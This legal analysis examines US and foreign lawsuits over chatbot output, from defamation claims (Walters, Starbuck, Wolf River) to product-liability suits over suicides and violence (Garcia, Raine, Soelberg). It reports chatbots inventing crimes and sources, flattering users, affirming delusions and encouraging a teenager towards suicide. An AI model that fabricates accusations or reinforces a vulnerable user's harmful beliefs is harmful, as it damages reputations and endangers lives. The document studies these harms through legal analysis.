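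Proving publication is harder when the plaintiff doesn't know who received the statement. A newspaper prints the same words for everyone, so anyone can buy a copy and bring it to court. A chatbot generates a new answer for each user. If you ask it about yourself and it makes up a criminal conviction, you have shown what it can produce, but not that anyone else has read the claim.

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, faced this problem when he sued Google in October 2025. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), Judge Adams of the Delaware Superior Court listed the 22 outputs Starbuck complained of, dated from 14 August to 17 October 2025. They included invented accusations of sexual assault, invented criminal convictions and, four times, the claim that he was involved in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Google did not contend that any of it was true.

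Starbuck's complaint did not identify who received each output. It mentioned a woman who asked him about assault allegations and someone who seemed to believe he had taken part in the riot. It also alleged that Google's AI had given 2,843,917 as the number of users who received false statements about him.

Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to trust this figure from software he accused of constant fabrication. The objection is a good one, because a chatbot doesn't normally have access to other people's conversations, and language models tend to invent very exact numbers when asked for them.

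But Google had filed a motion to dismiss, and Delaware's standard for surviving one is even lower than the federal standard. It is enough that the plaintiff could conceivably win, whereas a federal complaint must be plausible. Adams thought the software might have counted users and reported the total correctly, and inferred that some of them had received the 22 outputs. On 24 July 2026 the judge denied Google's motion entirely.

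Starbuck will need better evidence later. His lawyer conceded at the hearing that the two people who approached him would probably have to give their names and testify. Google's records of conversations may be more useful evidence, if it has kept them. Starbuck can now ask for them in discovery, when each side has to hand over relevant material.

### Warnings that the software may be wrong

A statement is defamatory only if a reasonable reader would take it to describe actual facts. In *Walters*, Cason considered what Riehl knew. Riehl had used ChatGPT before, knew it could give "flat-out fictional responses", and had seen OpenAI's disclaimers. According to passages of the order quoted by the think tank AEI, ChatGPT had also warned him that it could not open the link and had no information about the period when the foundation filed its complaint. Riehl also had the real complaint.

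Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025) reported that Walters had called OpenAI "the high-tech equivalent of the neighborhood gossip", who begins with "I don't know if this is true or not, but". The comparison is good because a gossip usually can't escape liability by admitting uncertainty. It works better against the standing disclaimers than against the message about the link. A notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes applies equally to its correct answers, so it doesn't help anyone decide which to distrust. But a message that the software can't open a document should make people suspicious of any summary it then gives.

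Goldman points out that if disclaimers are enough to defeat liability, nobody will be able to win a case like this. The ruling doesn't have to reach that far, because it was about a reader who, like Riehl, had the court papers in front of him, and most people who ask a chatbot about a stranger don't.

Other American judges have so far avoided the question. Judge Adams refused to rely on Google's disclaimers because the record didn't show which warnings had appeared to which users. Adams also noted that Delaware law, unlike the test Google took from *Walters*, doesn't require the reader to have believed the statement.

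A federal court in Chicago was similarly cautious in a suit by James Keene, a former FBI operative whose story inspired the television series *Black Bird*. Google's AI had described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women, apparently confusing him with the convicted kidnapper he had informed on. Google argued that its AI Overviews were starting points for research and carried a notice that AI "may include mistakes". Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that Judge Thomas Durkin let part of the case proceed in September 2026 and treated the presence of any disclaimer as a disputed fact.

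The Munich court gave much less weight than the Georgia court to what users know about AI when it ruled for the publishing house. The facts partly explain the difference, since the Munich overview carried no warning and its likely readers were shoppers who knew little about the business.

The two courts also started from different principles. Cason asked whether the accusation would have misled this particular reader, while the Munich judges held Google responsible even if readers could have discovered the error. The Munich approach seems better for search summaries. It is less clear how the Munich court would have treated a prominent, specific warning, such as a line saying that none of the linked pages mentions this company.

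### What counts as care

Walters would have lost even if Riehl had believed the output. Georgia courts compare a defendant with a reasonable publisher who has the skill and experience normal in its profession. Walters offered no evidence of what such a publisher would have done, or that OpenAI had done less.

OpenAI's expert, Dr White, testified that the company had gone to great lengths to reduce hallucinations when training and refining its models, and called these efforts "industry-leading". Walters did not rebut the expert, so Judge Cason had only one side's account of what careful developers do. The judge also counted OpenAI's warnings to users as a form of care.

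He argued instead that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, because it knew the chatbot would invent things. Cason rejected this argument because it would make OpenAI liable for any mistake "no matter the care it took to reduce the risk of errors". That would amount to strict liability, but Georgia's defamation law requires negligence.

The ruling seems correct on the narrow point that a company isn't careless just because it knows errors are inevitable. Every newspaper publisher knows it will print some errors next year, and nobody thinks it is negligent to keep publishing. But a decent newspaper also has someone check an accusation of embezzlement before printing it, so it is reasonable to ask what a company that expects errors did about the most damaging ones.

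The version of ChatGPT that Riehl used could not open links, so OpenAI could have programmed it to refuse whenever someone supplied only a web address and asked for a summary of the page. This would have had little drawback beyond annoying a few users. Cason treated ChatGPT's first reply about the link as a warning, which helped OpenAI. Walters could have used the same reply to argue that the software was able to give the right answer, and that OpenAI should have made it stick to that answer when Riehl asked again.

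A plaintiff with more money for experts could go further and ask for the company's test results. The plaintiff could try to find out whether anyone tested how often the model invents a criminal record when asked about a named person, and whether managers turned down a check that engineers had proposed. Neither inquiry requires proof that anyone read the sentence about Walters. A court would then have to decide whether the missing precaution was worth its cost.

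### Doing what everyone else does

Cason relied heavily on comparing OpenAI with the rest of the industry. Goldman objects that OpenAI is so dominant that it more or less sets the standard it has to meet, while smaller developers without its resources may fall short. Comparing developers is also a problem if they are all careless in the same way, because then none of them departs from what the others do.

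American courts can find a company negligent even if it took the same precautions as the rest of its industry. In March 1928, two tugs towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast met a gale off New Jersey, and two of the barges sank. Working radios would have let the crews hear the weather forecasts and take shelter, but hardly any tug company supplied radios at the time. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), named after one of the tugs, the federal appeals court in New York still held the owner liable. Judge Learned Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. Courts treat what other firms do as evidence of reasonable care, but they make the final decision.

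On that reasoning, a developer couldn't excuse itself by showing that none of its rivals checks accusations of crime against a source either. But *The T.J. Hooper* might not have helped Walters. Georgia's test for publishers refers to the skill that members of the profession normally exercise. It resembles the test for medical malpractice, where courts have traditionally let the profession's own customs decide. A plaintiff in Georgia may therefore need an expert to testify that competent developers already do more. Such testimony would have been hard to get when Riehl used the product, which was then five months old, but it should be easier now that many companies offer chatbots and their error rates can be compared.

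### Whose knowledge counts at Google

Walters was a public figure, so he also had to prove actual malice, and he had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI knew the output would probably be false. Goldman reads the ruling as implying that taking steps against hallucination always rules out actual malice. That would be too generous, because a company can work hard to reduce hallucinations in general and still ignore a letter about a particular one.

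Starbuck alleges that he complained to Google several times before its AI produced the outputs he is suing over. In December 2023 he learned that Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, was linking him to a white supremacist and would argue for his execution if someone asked it to. He complained on X, tagging Google and its chief executive, and a Google employee contacted him the same day. In February 2024 Google merged Bard into its newer tool, Gemini. Later that month he complained again, and the employee replied that she had tried to help without success and had just resigned. He wrote to Google on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and both letters reached its legal department. The first of the 22 outputs in his lawsuit appeared two days after the second letter.

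A plaintiff suing a company has to prove actual malice in the people responsible for the publication, not just in the organisation as a whole. Google argued that Starbuck had written to its lawyers, who do not run its AI. Adams replied that courts have barely considered who counts as responsible in such a case, that managing an AI tool is "certainly a team effort", and that the legal department might include the right people.

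The judge had not seen the letters and did not know which falsehoods they mentioned. But the letters might have listed the same 22 claims and reached the people who police the software's output, and those people might have been able to act but done nothing. Adams held that this would be evidence of actual malice. The decision is modest because so much of it depends on what was possible. Still, it suggests that looking at the employees who could have stopped a statement is a workable way to apply the rule when the statement has no author.

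Starbuck's argument also does not depend on treating the software as if it had a mind, because he needs to prove only that people read his letters and understood them. In *Bouck*, by contrast, Judge Seeborg seemed close to treating whatever Meta's automated screening had processed as something Meta knew.

Two of his other allegations are much weaker. One is that Google's AI generated an admission of a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Adams called the theory sensational but would not disregard it before discovery. It seems unlikely to survive much beyond that, because a language model's output is not reliable evidence of its engineers' motives and often reflects whatever the user suggests.

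The other allegation is that the software fabricated its sources. Courts treat fabrication by a journalist as evidence of actual malice because the journalist must know that the source is invented. Fabrication by a model is not evidence of what any employee knew.

Adams expressly left open the largest question, whether claims like Starbuck's are viable. Google had assumed, for this motion only, that an AI output can be defamatory. Its three arguments concerned publication, actual malice and damages, and it did not raise Section 230.

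### Blocking a falsehood after a complaint

In *Large Libel Models?* (2023), Eugene Volokh, a law professor who writes on free speech, had already proposed that a company can be liable if someone tells it that its model is producing a particular false accusation and it makes no reasonable effort to block that accusation. The liability would cover later outputs that repeat the accusation, because by then the company knows about it. He also thought a negligence claim might succeed where a company had failed to take a feasible precaution, such as checking that the quotations its model produces are real.

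The proposal fits chatbots better than newspapers in one respect. A newspaper usually hears about a mistake after printing it, too late for the complaint to affect what the editor knew at publication. A chatbot publishes a new answer each time someone asks, so a complaint about the first answer can reach the company before it publishes later ones.

A filter may fail because the model can repeat the falsehood in new words. A filter that withholds any answer containing both "Walters" and "embezzled" will miss a claim that Walters diverted the foundation's money. One that withholds every answer about Walters and money will also remove true information. A company could use a second model to compare the meaning of each answer with a list of known falsehoods. That should catch most paraphrases, though it would cause some delay and make some mistakes.

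Both sides can cite what has happened after complaints to Google. Keene says he complained twice in May 2025 and that Google privately apologised for an unknown error. Yet according to Bot Mutiny, his amended complaint alleges that in June 2026 an AI Overview again described him as serving a life sentence without parole. A filter that compared meanings ought to have caught that repeated accusation. Later overviews allegedly contained different claims, such as that he was a former "drug-dealing kingpin", which the filter would probably have missed.

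Starbuck's list is an even harder case for Volokh's rule. None of the 22 outputs repeats the claim about the white supremacist that he first complained about in 2023, and many have little in common with each other. If the company had blocked one falsehood at a time, he would have had to keep writing letters about new ones indefinitely.

After several complaints, however, a company knows more generally that its model is unreliable about this person. It could then withhold any claim about the person's criminal record or sexual conduct unless a reliable source supports it. OpenAI seems to have tried a cruder method. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped mid-response whenever it was about to produce certain names, including that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor it had falsely described as having gone to prison for bribery. Blocking a name also stops paraphrases of a false claim about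 that person, but it prevents the model from naming anyone else who shares the name.

Companies would also get complaints from people who really were convicted. The rule is therefore easiest to apply when the complaint contains something an employee can check, such as a court record, or points out that the cited page doesn't mention the person. A denial alone shouldn't be enough to prove that the company knew the output was false.

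A rule based on complaints also does not help people who are harmed by a falsehood before they learn of it. They need a court to find that the company designed or tested the software carelessly.

### Lost contracts and a cancelled concert

Finally, the plaintiff must prove harm. Many states presume it for grave accusations, including those of crime. But Walters admitted in his testimony that he had suffered none, and Cason held that this overcame the presumption. Starbuck relied on his fear that someone might attack him or his family over things he never did, and Adams accepted this as enough for now.

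Financial loss is usually difficult to trace. People who read that a company cheats its customers tend to go elsewhere without explaining why.

Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, has unusually direct evidence that a falsehood lost it customers. Its sales staff noticed a run of cancelled contracts in late 2024, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. Former customers explained that they had read on Google that the company had settled a lawsuit by the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices, but no government had ever sued it.

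Wolf River sued Google in March 2025. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) quotes Wolf River's allegation that one customer ended a $150,000 contract even after the chief executive explained that the claims were false. The company put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. The later estimate looks ambitious, but proving only a few cancellations would put the company in a much better position than Walters.

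The same post suggests that Wolf River is not a public figure. If so, Wolf River would probably have to prove only negligence. It could start with its allegation that none of the pages Google cited contained the claims. Google could have checked for that automatically, as the Munich court pointed out in the publisher's case.

So far the two sides have mostly argued about which court should hear the case. Google tried to move it to federal court, but a judge sent it back to Minnesota's courts on 9 January 2026 because Google had missed the 30-day deadline. No court seems to have ruled on fault yet.

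A Canadian case may test whether Google can be liable without proof of fault. Ashley MacIsaac, a fiddler from Nova Scotia, sued Google after a First Nation cancelled his concert in December 2025 because an AI Overview had wrongly described him as a sex offender. In Canada a defamation plaintiff doesn't have to prove carelessness. If MacIsaac shows that Google published a damaging statement about him to someone else, Google will need a defence, such as truth or responsible reporting on a matter of public interest. OpenAI won in Georgia partly because Walters had no evidence of what a careful developer would do, but MacIsaac doesn't need such evidence to make his case.

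## Is a chatbot a product, and can its words make it defective?

Unlike MacIsaac, most people who sue over AI output in the United States have to prove that somebody was careless. The main exception is a claim over a defective product. Such a claim also suits unreviewed output, because the plaintiff criticises the design of the whole system, so it doesn't matter that nobody at the company saw the harmful message.

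Product liability would not have helped Walters or Starbuck, because it covers injuries and property damage. American courts generally leave damaged reputations and purely financial losses to other kinds of claim. Many of the people now arguing that chatbots are products are relatives of someone who died.

### A mushroom book and an airport chart

In 1988 two mushroom enthusiasts picked and ate wild mushrooms after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. Both became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued the American publisher, G.P. Putnam's Sons, which had bought finished copies from a British publisher and had neither written nor edited the text.

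In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit ruled for the publisher. The court accepted that a book is a product as a physical object, but declined to extend strict liability to the ideas in it because people might then be afraid to publish. The negligence claim also failed because the court held that publishers have no duty to check the accuracy of what they publish. It added that First Amendment concerns weighed against creating such a duty.

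The poisoned readers had pointed out that courts treated aeronautical charts as products. In November 1964 an airliner crashed while approaching Las Vegas, killing everyone on board. Jeppesen, a chart publisher, had drawn the government's data for the approach as two pictures, one from above and one from the side. They appeared to use the same scale, but one covered 15 miles and the other 3. Although the figures printed on the chart were correct, the Ninth Circuit agreed in *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981) that the chart was a defective product, because pilots rely on the drawing to take in the information at a glance. In 1985 it upheld Jeppesen's liability for a chart that accurately reproduced a dangerous government procedure.

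The *Winter* judges compared an aeronautical chart to a compass, and the mushroom guide to a book about how to use a compass. A pilot flying in cloud follows the chart more or less mechanically, while a reader of the guide is supposed to compare, think and decide.

People use chatbots in both ways. Asking for an essay on poisonous fungi is like reading the encyclopedia, while eating a mushroom because a chatbot identified it as edible from a photograph is more like relying on an instrument. A Florida pastor's suit against OpenAI falls between the two. He alleges that ChatGPT gave him inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he delayed care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*).

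*Winter* offers AI companies limited help. Putnam was distributing somebody else's book, and the court's reason for not making it check the facts doesn't obviously cover a company whose own software composed the text. The judges also remarked that software that fails to do what it was designed for might count as a product. The remark wasn't part of the holding, but it shows that they would not treat everything containing information like a book.

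### Proving that a design is defective

American states use two main tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary customer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. Under the risk-benefit test, the court weighs the danger of the design against its usefulness and the cost of making it safer.

Florida's Supreme Court reaffirmed the consumer-expectation test in 2015 and refused to make plaintiffs prove that a safer design was available. California allows either that test or a risk-benefit test. Under California's version of the risk-benefit test, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This helps plaintiffs a lot when the company holds nearly all the evidence about how it trained and tested its model.

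The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in 2025, argue among other things that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). This test is attractive because jurors don't need an engineer to tell them that a chatbot shouldn't encourage a teenager to die. But California courts reserve it for products whose safety people can judge from everyday experience. OpenAI could argue that hardly anyone knows how safe a language model should be after months of conversation about despair. That argument seems weak when the complaint is about a message approving of suicide, but stronger when the complaint is that the chatbot was too agreeable.

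Under the risk-benefit test, the parties usually argue about whether there was a safer alternative. An expert identifies a design that was feasible when the company released the product, and tries to show that it would have reduced the harm without making the product much less useful. With software, the expert can run the same conversations through the released version and the altered one, then count the dangerous answers and needless refusals from each. The alternative might be a rival's model, or the company's own model with a safeguard its engineers had proposed. A safeguard the company added after the lawsuit may help show what was feasible, although courts restrict that kind of evidence.

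The test conversations would have to be long. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation went on, so an expert who tested only single questions might find nothing wrong.

False alarms are probably the main drawback of a safeguard. Suppose, with invented figures, one user in 1,000 is at risk of suicide, and a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. For every million users, it correctly flags 900 and wrongly flags 9,990, or about eleven false alarms for each correct one. If the detector only displays a hotline number, the mistakes do little harm. If it ends the conversation, thousands of people lose help with a novel or a psychology essay, and someone who is lonely but not suicidal gets cut off. A plaintiff would therefore do better to propose a specific response than to say that OpenAI should have detected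 the danger.

A company can also be liable for failing to warn users about dangers that it knows of, or should know of, and that they would not recognise themselves. The plaintiff doesn't have to show that a better design was possible, but must show that a warning would have changed what happened. A notice that a chatbot can make mistakes covers accuracy, but it would not warn a parent that a child might fall in love with the chatbot.

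### The boy and the Daenerys character

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he downloaded Character.AI in April 2023. The app was rated for ages 12 and over, and users talked to invented characters much as they would text a friend. The characters wrote "Uhm" and "Heh", displayed an ellipsis as if someone were typing, and often insisted they were real people. Sewell fell in love with one based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*, and had sexual conversations with another.

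He withdrew from his family and gave up basketball. A therapist diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder but did not know about the app and suspected social media. His parents took away his phone on 23 February 2024. Five days later he found it, exchanged a few last messages with the Daenerys character and killed himself.

This account comes from his mother, Megan Garcia. Judge Anne Conway had to accept it as true when she ruled on the companies' motions to dismiss in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025). Character Technologies, which ran the app, argued that it provided a service. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* reports that the company also relied on the fact that software is not a tangible good.

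Conway agreed that courts do not generally treat ideas, words or images as products. Judges had rejected claims that the content of a video game or the *Dungeons & Dragons* rulebooks made them defective. But a Florida trial court had treated Lyft's app as a product when someone hit by a Lyft driver alleged that the app had distracted the driver. That complaint was about how the app worked, not the ideas it expressed.

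Conway found both kinds of complaint in Garcia's case. Garcia objected to what the characters had written about sex and suicide. She also objected that the app did not confirm users' ages, did not let them report problems or exclude indecent content, and had characters with human mannerisms. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were "only possible because of the alleged design defects". She held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from those defects rather than from the ideas or expressions within it.

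The last messages show why Garcia needed to sue over the design. The Daenerys character asked Sewell to "come home" to her. Those words would be harmless in almost any other conversation. A filter looking for talk of suicide would have let them through, and so might a person who read only that message. They were dangerous because of the ten months of messages before them, in which Sewell had written about getting back to her from a cruel world.

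Conway also let the negligence claim proceed. A company normally has no duty to prevent a suicide unless it has custody of the person, as a hospital does. But Florida law imposes a duty on anyone who creates a foreseeable risk to others and can control it. Garcia's allegation that the defendants had known of the risks when they released the app was enough for the claim to proceed. The failure-to-warn claim survived because Garcia said she would have stopped her son from using the app if she had known its dangers. Conway dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

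### Google's part in the app

Character Technologies' founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked on a chatbot model called LaMDA at Google. In 2021 they wanted to release it, and Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left that November to start the company. Google later supplied Character Technologies with computing power. In August 2024, Google licensed the company's model in a deal worth $2.7 billion and rehired both men.

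Google said it had neither made nor distributed the app, but a component maker can be liable for harm done by the finished product if its component is defective, or if it substantially participates in building the component into the product and thereby makes the product defective. Conway held that the app's use of technology Google had published would not by itself make Google a component maker. Garcia alleged more than that, including that Google had contributed intellectual property and that the app could not have run without processors Google provided.

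The part about processors is a little worrying for cloud companies, since almost every AI developer rents processors. Conway relied on Google's alleged "considerable level of involvement" in Character Technologies' model, but a court that required less involvement could treat a company as a designer merely for supplying processors or electricity.

She also allowed a claim that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. Aiding and abetting requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it. Garcia pointed to Google's internal research on the dangers of its own models, and Conway noted that Google had allegedly tailored its services to Character Technologies' needs.

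In July 2025, according to the National Law Review, Conway refused to let the defendants appeal early. The case settled in January 2026, before any appeals court had reviewed her reasoning.

### Twelve cases in San Francisco

The largest group of American claims over ChatGPT is in California. In *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy of the state's Superior Court ordered twelve suits coordinated under one judge on 3 February. He recommended San Francisco for the proceedings.

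The seven plaintiffs or families who asked for coordination had sued in November 2025. Four suits concern people who died, and three concern people who say ChatGPT harmed them. The plaintiffs' lawyers allege that OpenAI released ChatGPT without reasonable safety testing and designed it in ways that made users psychologically dependent. They cite its stored memory of intimate details, human-like displays of empathy, sycophancy (flattering users and agreeing with them), persistent efforts to prolong conversations, and constant availability.

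OpenAI supported coordination. Adam Raine's parents opposed it, as did First County Bank, the executor for a woman whose son killed her. They presumably expected coordination to cause delay, and it did. Murphy paused all the cases and barred new motions about evidence or the adequacy of the complaints until a coordination judge took over.

Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself after talking to ChatGPT for hundreds of hours. His own estate is suing OpenAI, and says that the chatbot confirmed his belief that his family was spying on him and persuaded him that his mother was trying to kill him. The suit is in federal court before Judge Richard Seeborg, who also decided *Bouck*. In April 2026 he refused to dismiss it or wait for the state case, and accused OpenAI of having "repeatedly misstat[ed] the law", according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal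 claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*.

A third group of suits concerns the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. The plaintiffs say ChatGPT encouraged the gunman or helped him plan. In October 2026 OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss three of the suits, arguing that ChatGPT "can't be considered a product, much less a defective one", in the words of Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Florida's attorney general has also opened a criminal investigation and brought what Rinkerman (2026) calls the first suit by a state against OpenAI.

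No court seems to have decided yet whether ChatGPT is a product, whether its output is protected speech in a case of this kind, or whether it caused any of these deaths. So *Garcia* is still the ruling both sides have to address, although it doesn't bind any of these judges.

### Design features that consist of words

In *USA Trends and Developments*, BakerHostetler lawyers Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026) regard *Garcia* as a continuation of the litigation over social media addiction. Plaintiffs in that litigation attacked endless feeds, notifications and missing parental controls, and their main product claims did not rest on other users' posts. The lawyers say the claims in *Garcia* likewise targeted the chatbot's architecture. That goes a little further than Conway, who found complaints about both content and design and let the product claims continue only as far as they concerned design.

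They also point out that a company may have to hand over its internal tests and risk assessments even if it eventually wins the case. Those records are about the only way for an outsider to learn whether the company knew of a safer design.

The March 2026 Los Angeles verdict against Meta and Google in *K.G.M. v. Meta* shows that a jury will award damages over an app's design. Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* describes infinite scrolling and the timing of notifications as engineering choices that Meta could have made differently. But the verdict does not establish that an app is a product, because the judge supervising the California social media cases had rejected the product liability claims in 2023 and allowed only the negligence claims to continue.

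A more important difference is that some chatbot features consist entirely of output. A lawyer can explain what is wrong with an endless feed, or with Character.AI's failure to confirm ages, without mentioning any content. But a lawyer can't explain what is wrong with a character that writes "Uhm" or claims to be human without referring to its words, and nobody can tell whether ChatGPT is sycophantic without reading its answers.

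One way to keep the distinction is to look at how a model tends to respond across many conversations. Suppose engineers train two versions of a model, and in 100 test conversations one goes along with a delusion 30 times and the other 3 times. Each failure consists of words, but the difference between the versions comes from a decision about training. The plaintiff can then use the fatal conversation as evidence that the design defect was present that day.

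This approach fits Soelberg's case fairly well, but it fits the pastor's less well because he may simply have received wrong answers. If plaintiffs can recast every wrong answer as a design defect, *Winter* protects nobody. A court could prevent that by requiring the plaintiff to identify the feature that produced the error and a workable alternative that would have produced fewer errors.

The argument is weakest in the insurer Nippon Life's suit against OpenAI over legal advice. According to the Stanford article, the defect is that ChatGPT lacked a mechanism for refusing, so it told a woman that her lawyer's advice was wrong. OpenAI could have built such a mechanism, but engineers would have to decide which opinions about lawyers it should block, and a court would then be regulating what ChatGPT may say about a subject.

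### The free-speech defence

AI companies have made little use of Section 230 in these cases, relying mainly on the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation* notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, seemed to distance AI companies from Section 230 at a Senate hearing in 2023.

Clay Calvert (2026), in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, thinks the First Amendment protects chatbot output. If he is right, most claims based on that output would fail, including those for negligence, unless the plaintiff could meet the Supreme Court's test for incitement. That test covers speech that is intended to produce imminent unlawful action and is likely to do so. Applying it literally would protect AI companies almost completely, because no employee writes the chatbot's messages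 or intends anything by them. The actual malice rule creates the same difficulty in defamation.

Past rulings support the defence, as courts have rejected claims that films, games and television programmes led someone to kill. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, the free-speech group FIRE complains that Conway gave the question only "a cursory analysis" before departing from decades of such rulings.

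Conway did analyse the question, though perhaps not at the length FIRE wanted. She accepted that Character Technologies could assert its users' right to receive speech, so the chatbot's own lack of rights did not settle the matter. The company compared its characters with those in video games, but Conway replied that it had to explain how they were alike, since games are protected because they communicate ideas. She relied on Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked in a 2024 case whether a platform that leaves moderation to a language model has made an expressive choice. Conway thought the characters' output resembled that situation, at least at that early stage of the case.

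Plaintiffs in a suit over the suicide of someone who used Google's Gemini go further, arguing that its "outputs are not speech at all", according to MLex's *Google can't hide behind First Amendment in suicide case, US plaintiffs argue* (2026). That seems too strong. If a state banned chatbots from criticising its governor, few people would say the First Amendment was irrelevant. People read chatbot answers for the ideas in them, and a reader's interest in ideas doesn't depend on who or what wrote them.

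Plaintiffs have a better reply that doesn't require courts to decide what counts as speech. A rule about age checks or breaks in long sessions does not single out any idea. A person's words can also lead to liability. Massachusetts convicted Michelle Carter of involuntary manslaughter for pressing her boyfriend to kill himself, and its highest court rejected her free-speech defence in 2019. Minnesota's Supreme Court drew the line differently in 2014, striking down a ban on encouraging or advising suicide as too broad but upholding the ban on assisting it. Chatbots hold private conversations, which may therefore be less protected than a song or a game offered to the public when they push a particular person towards death.

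That reply is strongest for the worst messages and weaker for sycophancy, because a court that orders a company to make its chatbot disagree more often is interfering with what the chatbot says on every subject. A judge might reasonably award damages over a chatbot's age checks but not over its tone.

In the Florida State case, a widow has told the court that OpenAI can't use the First Amendment to shield its conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). Calvert (2026) sympathises with the defence on this point, but writes in *Why Regulate Chatbots?* that the suit by Florida's attorney general probably gives other plaintiffs a playbook and, "win or lose", cannot be ignored.

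### ChatGPT as a service

American courts normally judge services by negligence. A therapist or tax adviser is liable for careless advice, but not for advice that turns out badly despite reasonable care. A chatbot resembles a service because the user pays a subscription fee or nothing at all, receives no physical object, and gets answers composed for that user alone. The company can also change the software overnight, whereas a car maker has to recall its cars.

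The plaintiffs answer that OpenAI trains a model once and supplies it to hundreds of millions of people, much as a manufacturer repeats one design, rather than advising each person individually. A fault in training reaches all of them. The California court's reasons for strict liability in *Bolger* apply fairly well, because the user can't inspect the model, and the developer can make it safer and spread the cost of injuries across its customers.

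Garcia's lawyers called the companies' approach "all or nothing", and Conway avoided having to choose. On her view the same app can be a product for a complaint about missing age checks and something else for a complaint about an idea. (The European Union has avoided this argument by including software in its definition of a product.)

If the companies win this point, they will still face negligence claims, but plaintiffs would have to prove carelessness and would lose the benefit of California's rule that makes the company justify its design. Plaintiffs might also find it harder to bring claims against businesses further up the supply chain, such as Garcia's claims against Google. The difference might be small in a case with damaging internal emails, but it would be much larger if OpenAI could show that it had tested carefully by the standards of the time and the product was dangerous anyway.

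### What caused the death

Suicide usually has several causes, and lawyers for AI companies will find some of them in the medical records. In its answer in the Raine case, OpenAI disputes the cause of Adam's death and cites his earlier problems. OpenAI also says ChatGPT directed him to crisis lines, relatives or other help more than 100 times, as Calvert reports.

That figure may be as useful to the parents as to OpenAI. They can argue that the software detected danger more than 100 times and continued the conversation. OpenAI would reply that cutting off a desperate teenager could be worse. This is the same dispute as the one about safer designs, and resolving it requires evidence about what happens to people when a chatbot stops answering them.

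The parents don't have to prove that ChatGPT was the only cause, because California courts generally ask whether the defect was a substantial factor in the harm. Plaintiffs can also argue that a user's vulnerability doesn't excuse a company that knew vulnerable people used its product, since the danger to those people made the design defective.

Plaintiffs in chatbot cases have better evidence than the families who sued over films and games, because the company's servers may hold a complete record of the conversation. That record could show whether the person raised suicide first, whether the chatbot discouraged outside help, and how its answers changed over time. An expert could even run the transcript up to a certain message through a safer version of the model a hundred times and see how it answers. But a different answer would have led the person to write something different, so the comparison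 loses its value after a turn or two.

Statistics may not settle an individual case either. Let $R$ be the risk of suicide among people who use a feature, divided by the risk among similar people who don't. If the feature only adds to the existing risk, the share of suicides among its users that would not have happened without it is $1 - 1/R$. A feature that raised the risk by half would give $R = 1.5$ and a share of one third. It would cause many deaths across a large population, but the statistics alone would suggest that it probably did not cause any given user's suicide. Statistics alone would support the plaintiff's case only if the feature more than doubled the risk. A transcript that shows the chatbot discouraging a call for help would give a family more specific evidence.

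When a chatbot user attacks someone else, the user's decision comes between the chatbot's words and the victim's harm. In the Florida State cases, OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It also argues that nobody should be liable just because a criminal used factual information. That must be right for most facts. For example, a library is not responsible for a burglary planned with one of its street maps.

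The argument is weaker if the chatbot helped someone who had described an attack. In 1997 the Fourth Circuit ruled that the First Amendment did not bar the relatives of three murder victims from suing the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of that ruling, that it intended to help criminals, and OpenAI has made no such concession. But OpenAI's software, unlike a book, receives the user's messages, so the plaintiffs can argue that it should have been designed to stop helping.

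Seeborg's ruling suggests that courts must examine each danger separately. He noted that whether GPT-4o, the model Soelberg used, caused his mother's death by encouraging delusions is not necessarily the same question as whether it caused his suicide. The same applies to warnings, because OpenAI might have known that the model could worsen a user's thoughts of self-harm without knowing that it could lead him to attack someone else. The mother's estate and the son's could therefore get different verdicts even if both rely on the same months of conversation.

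## What do the European Union's new product liability rules change?

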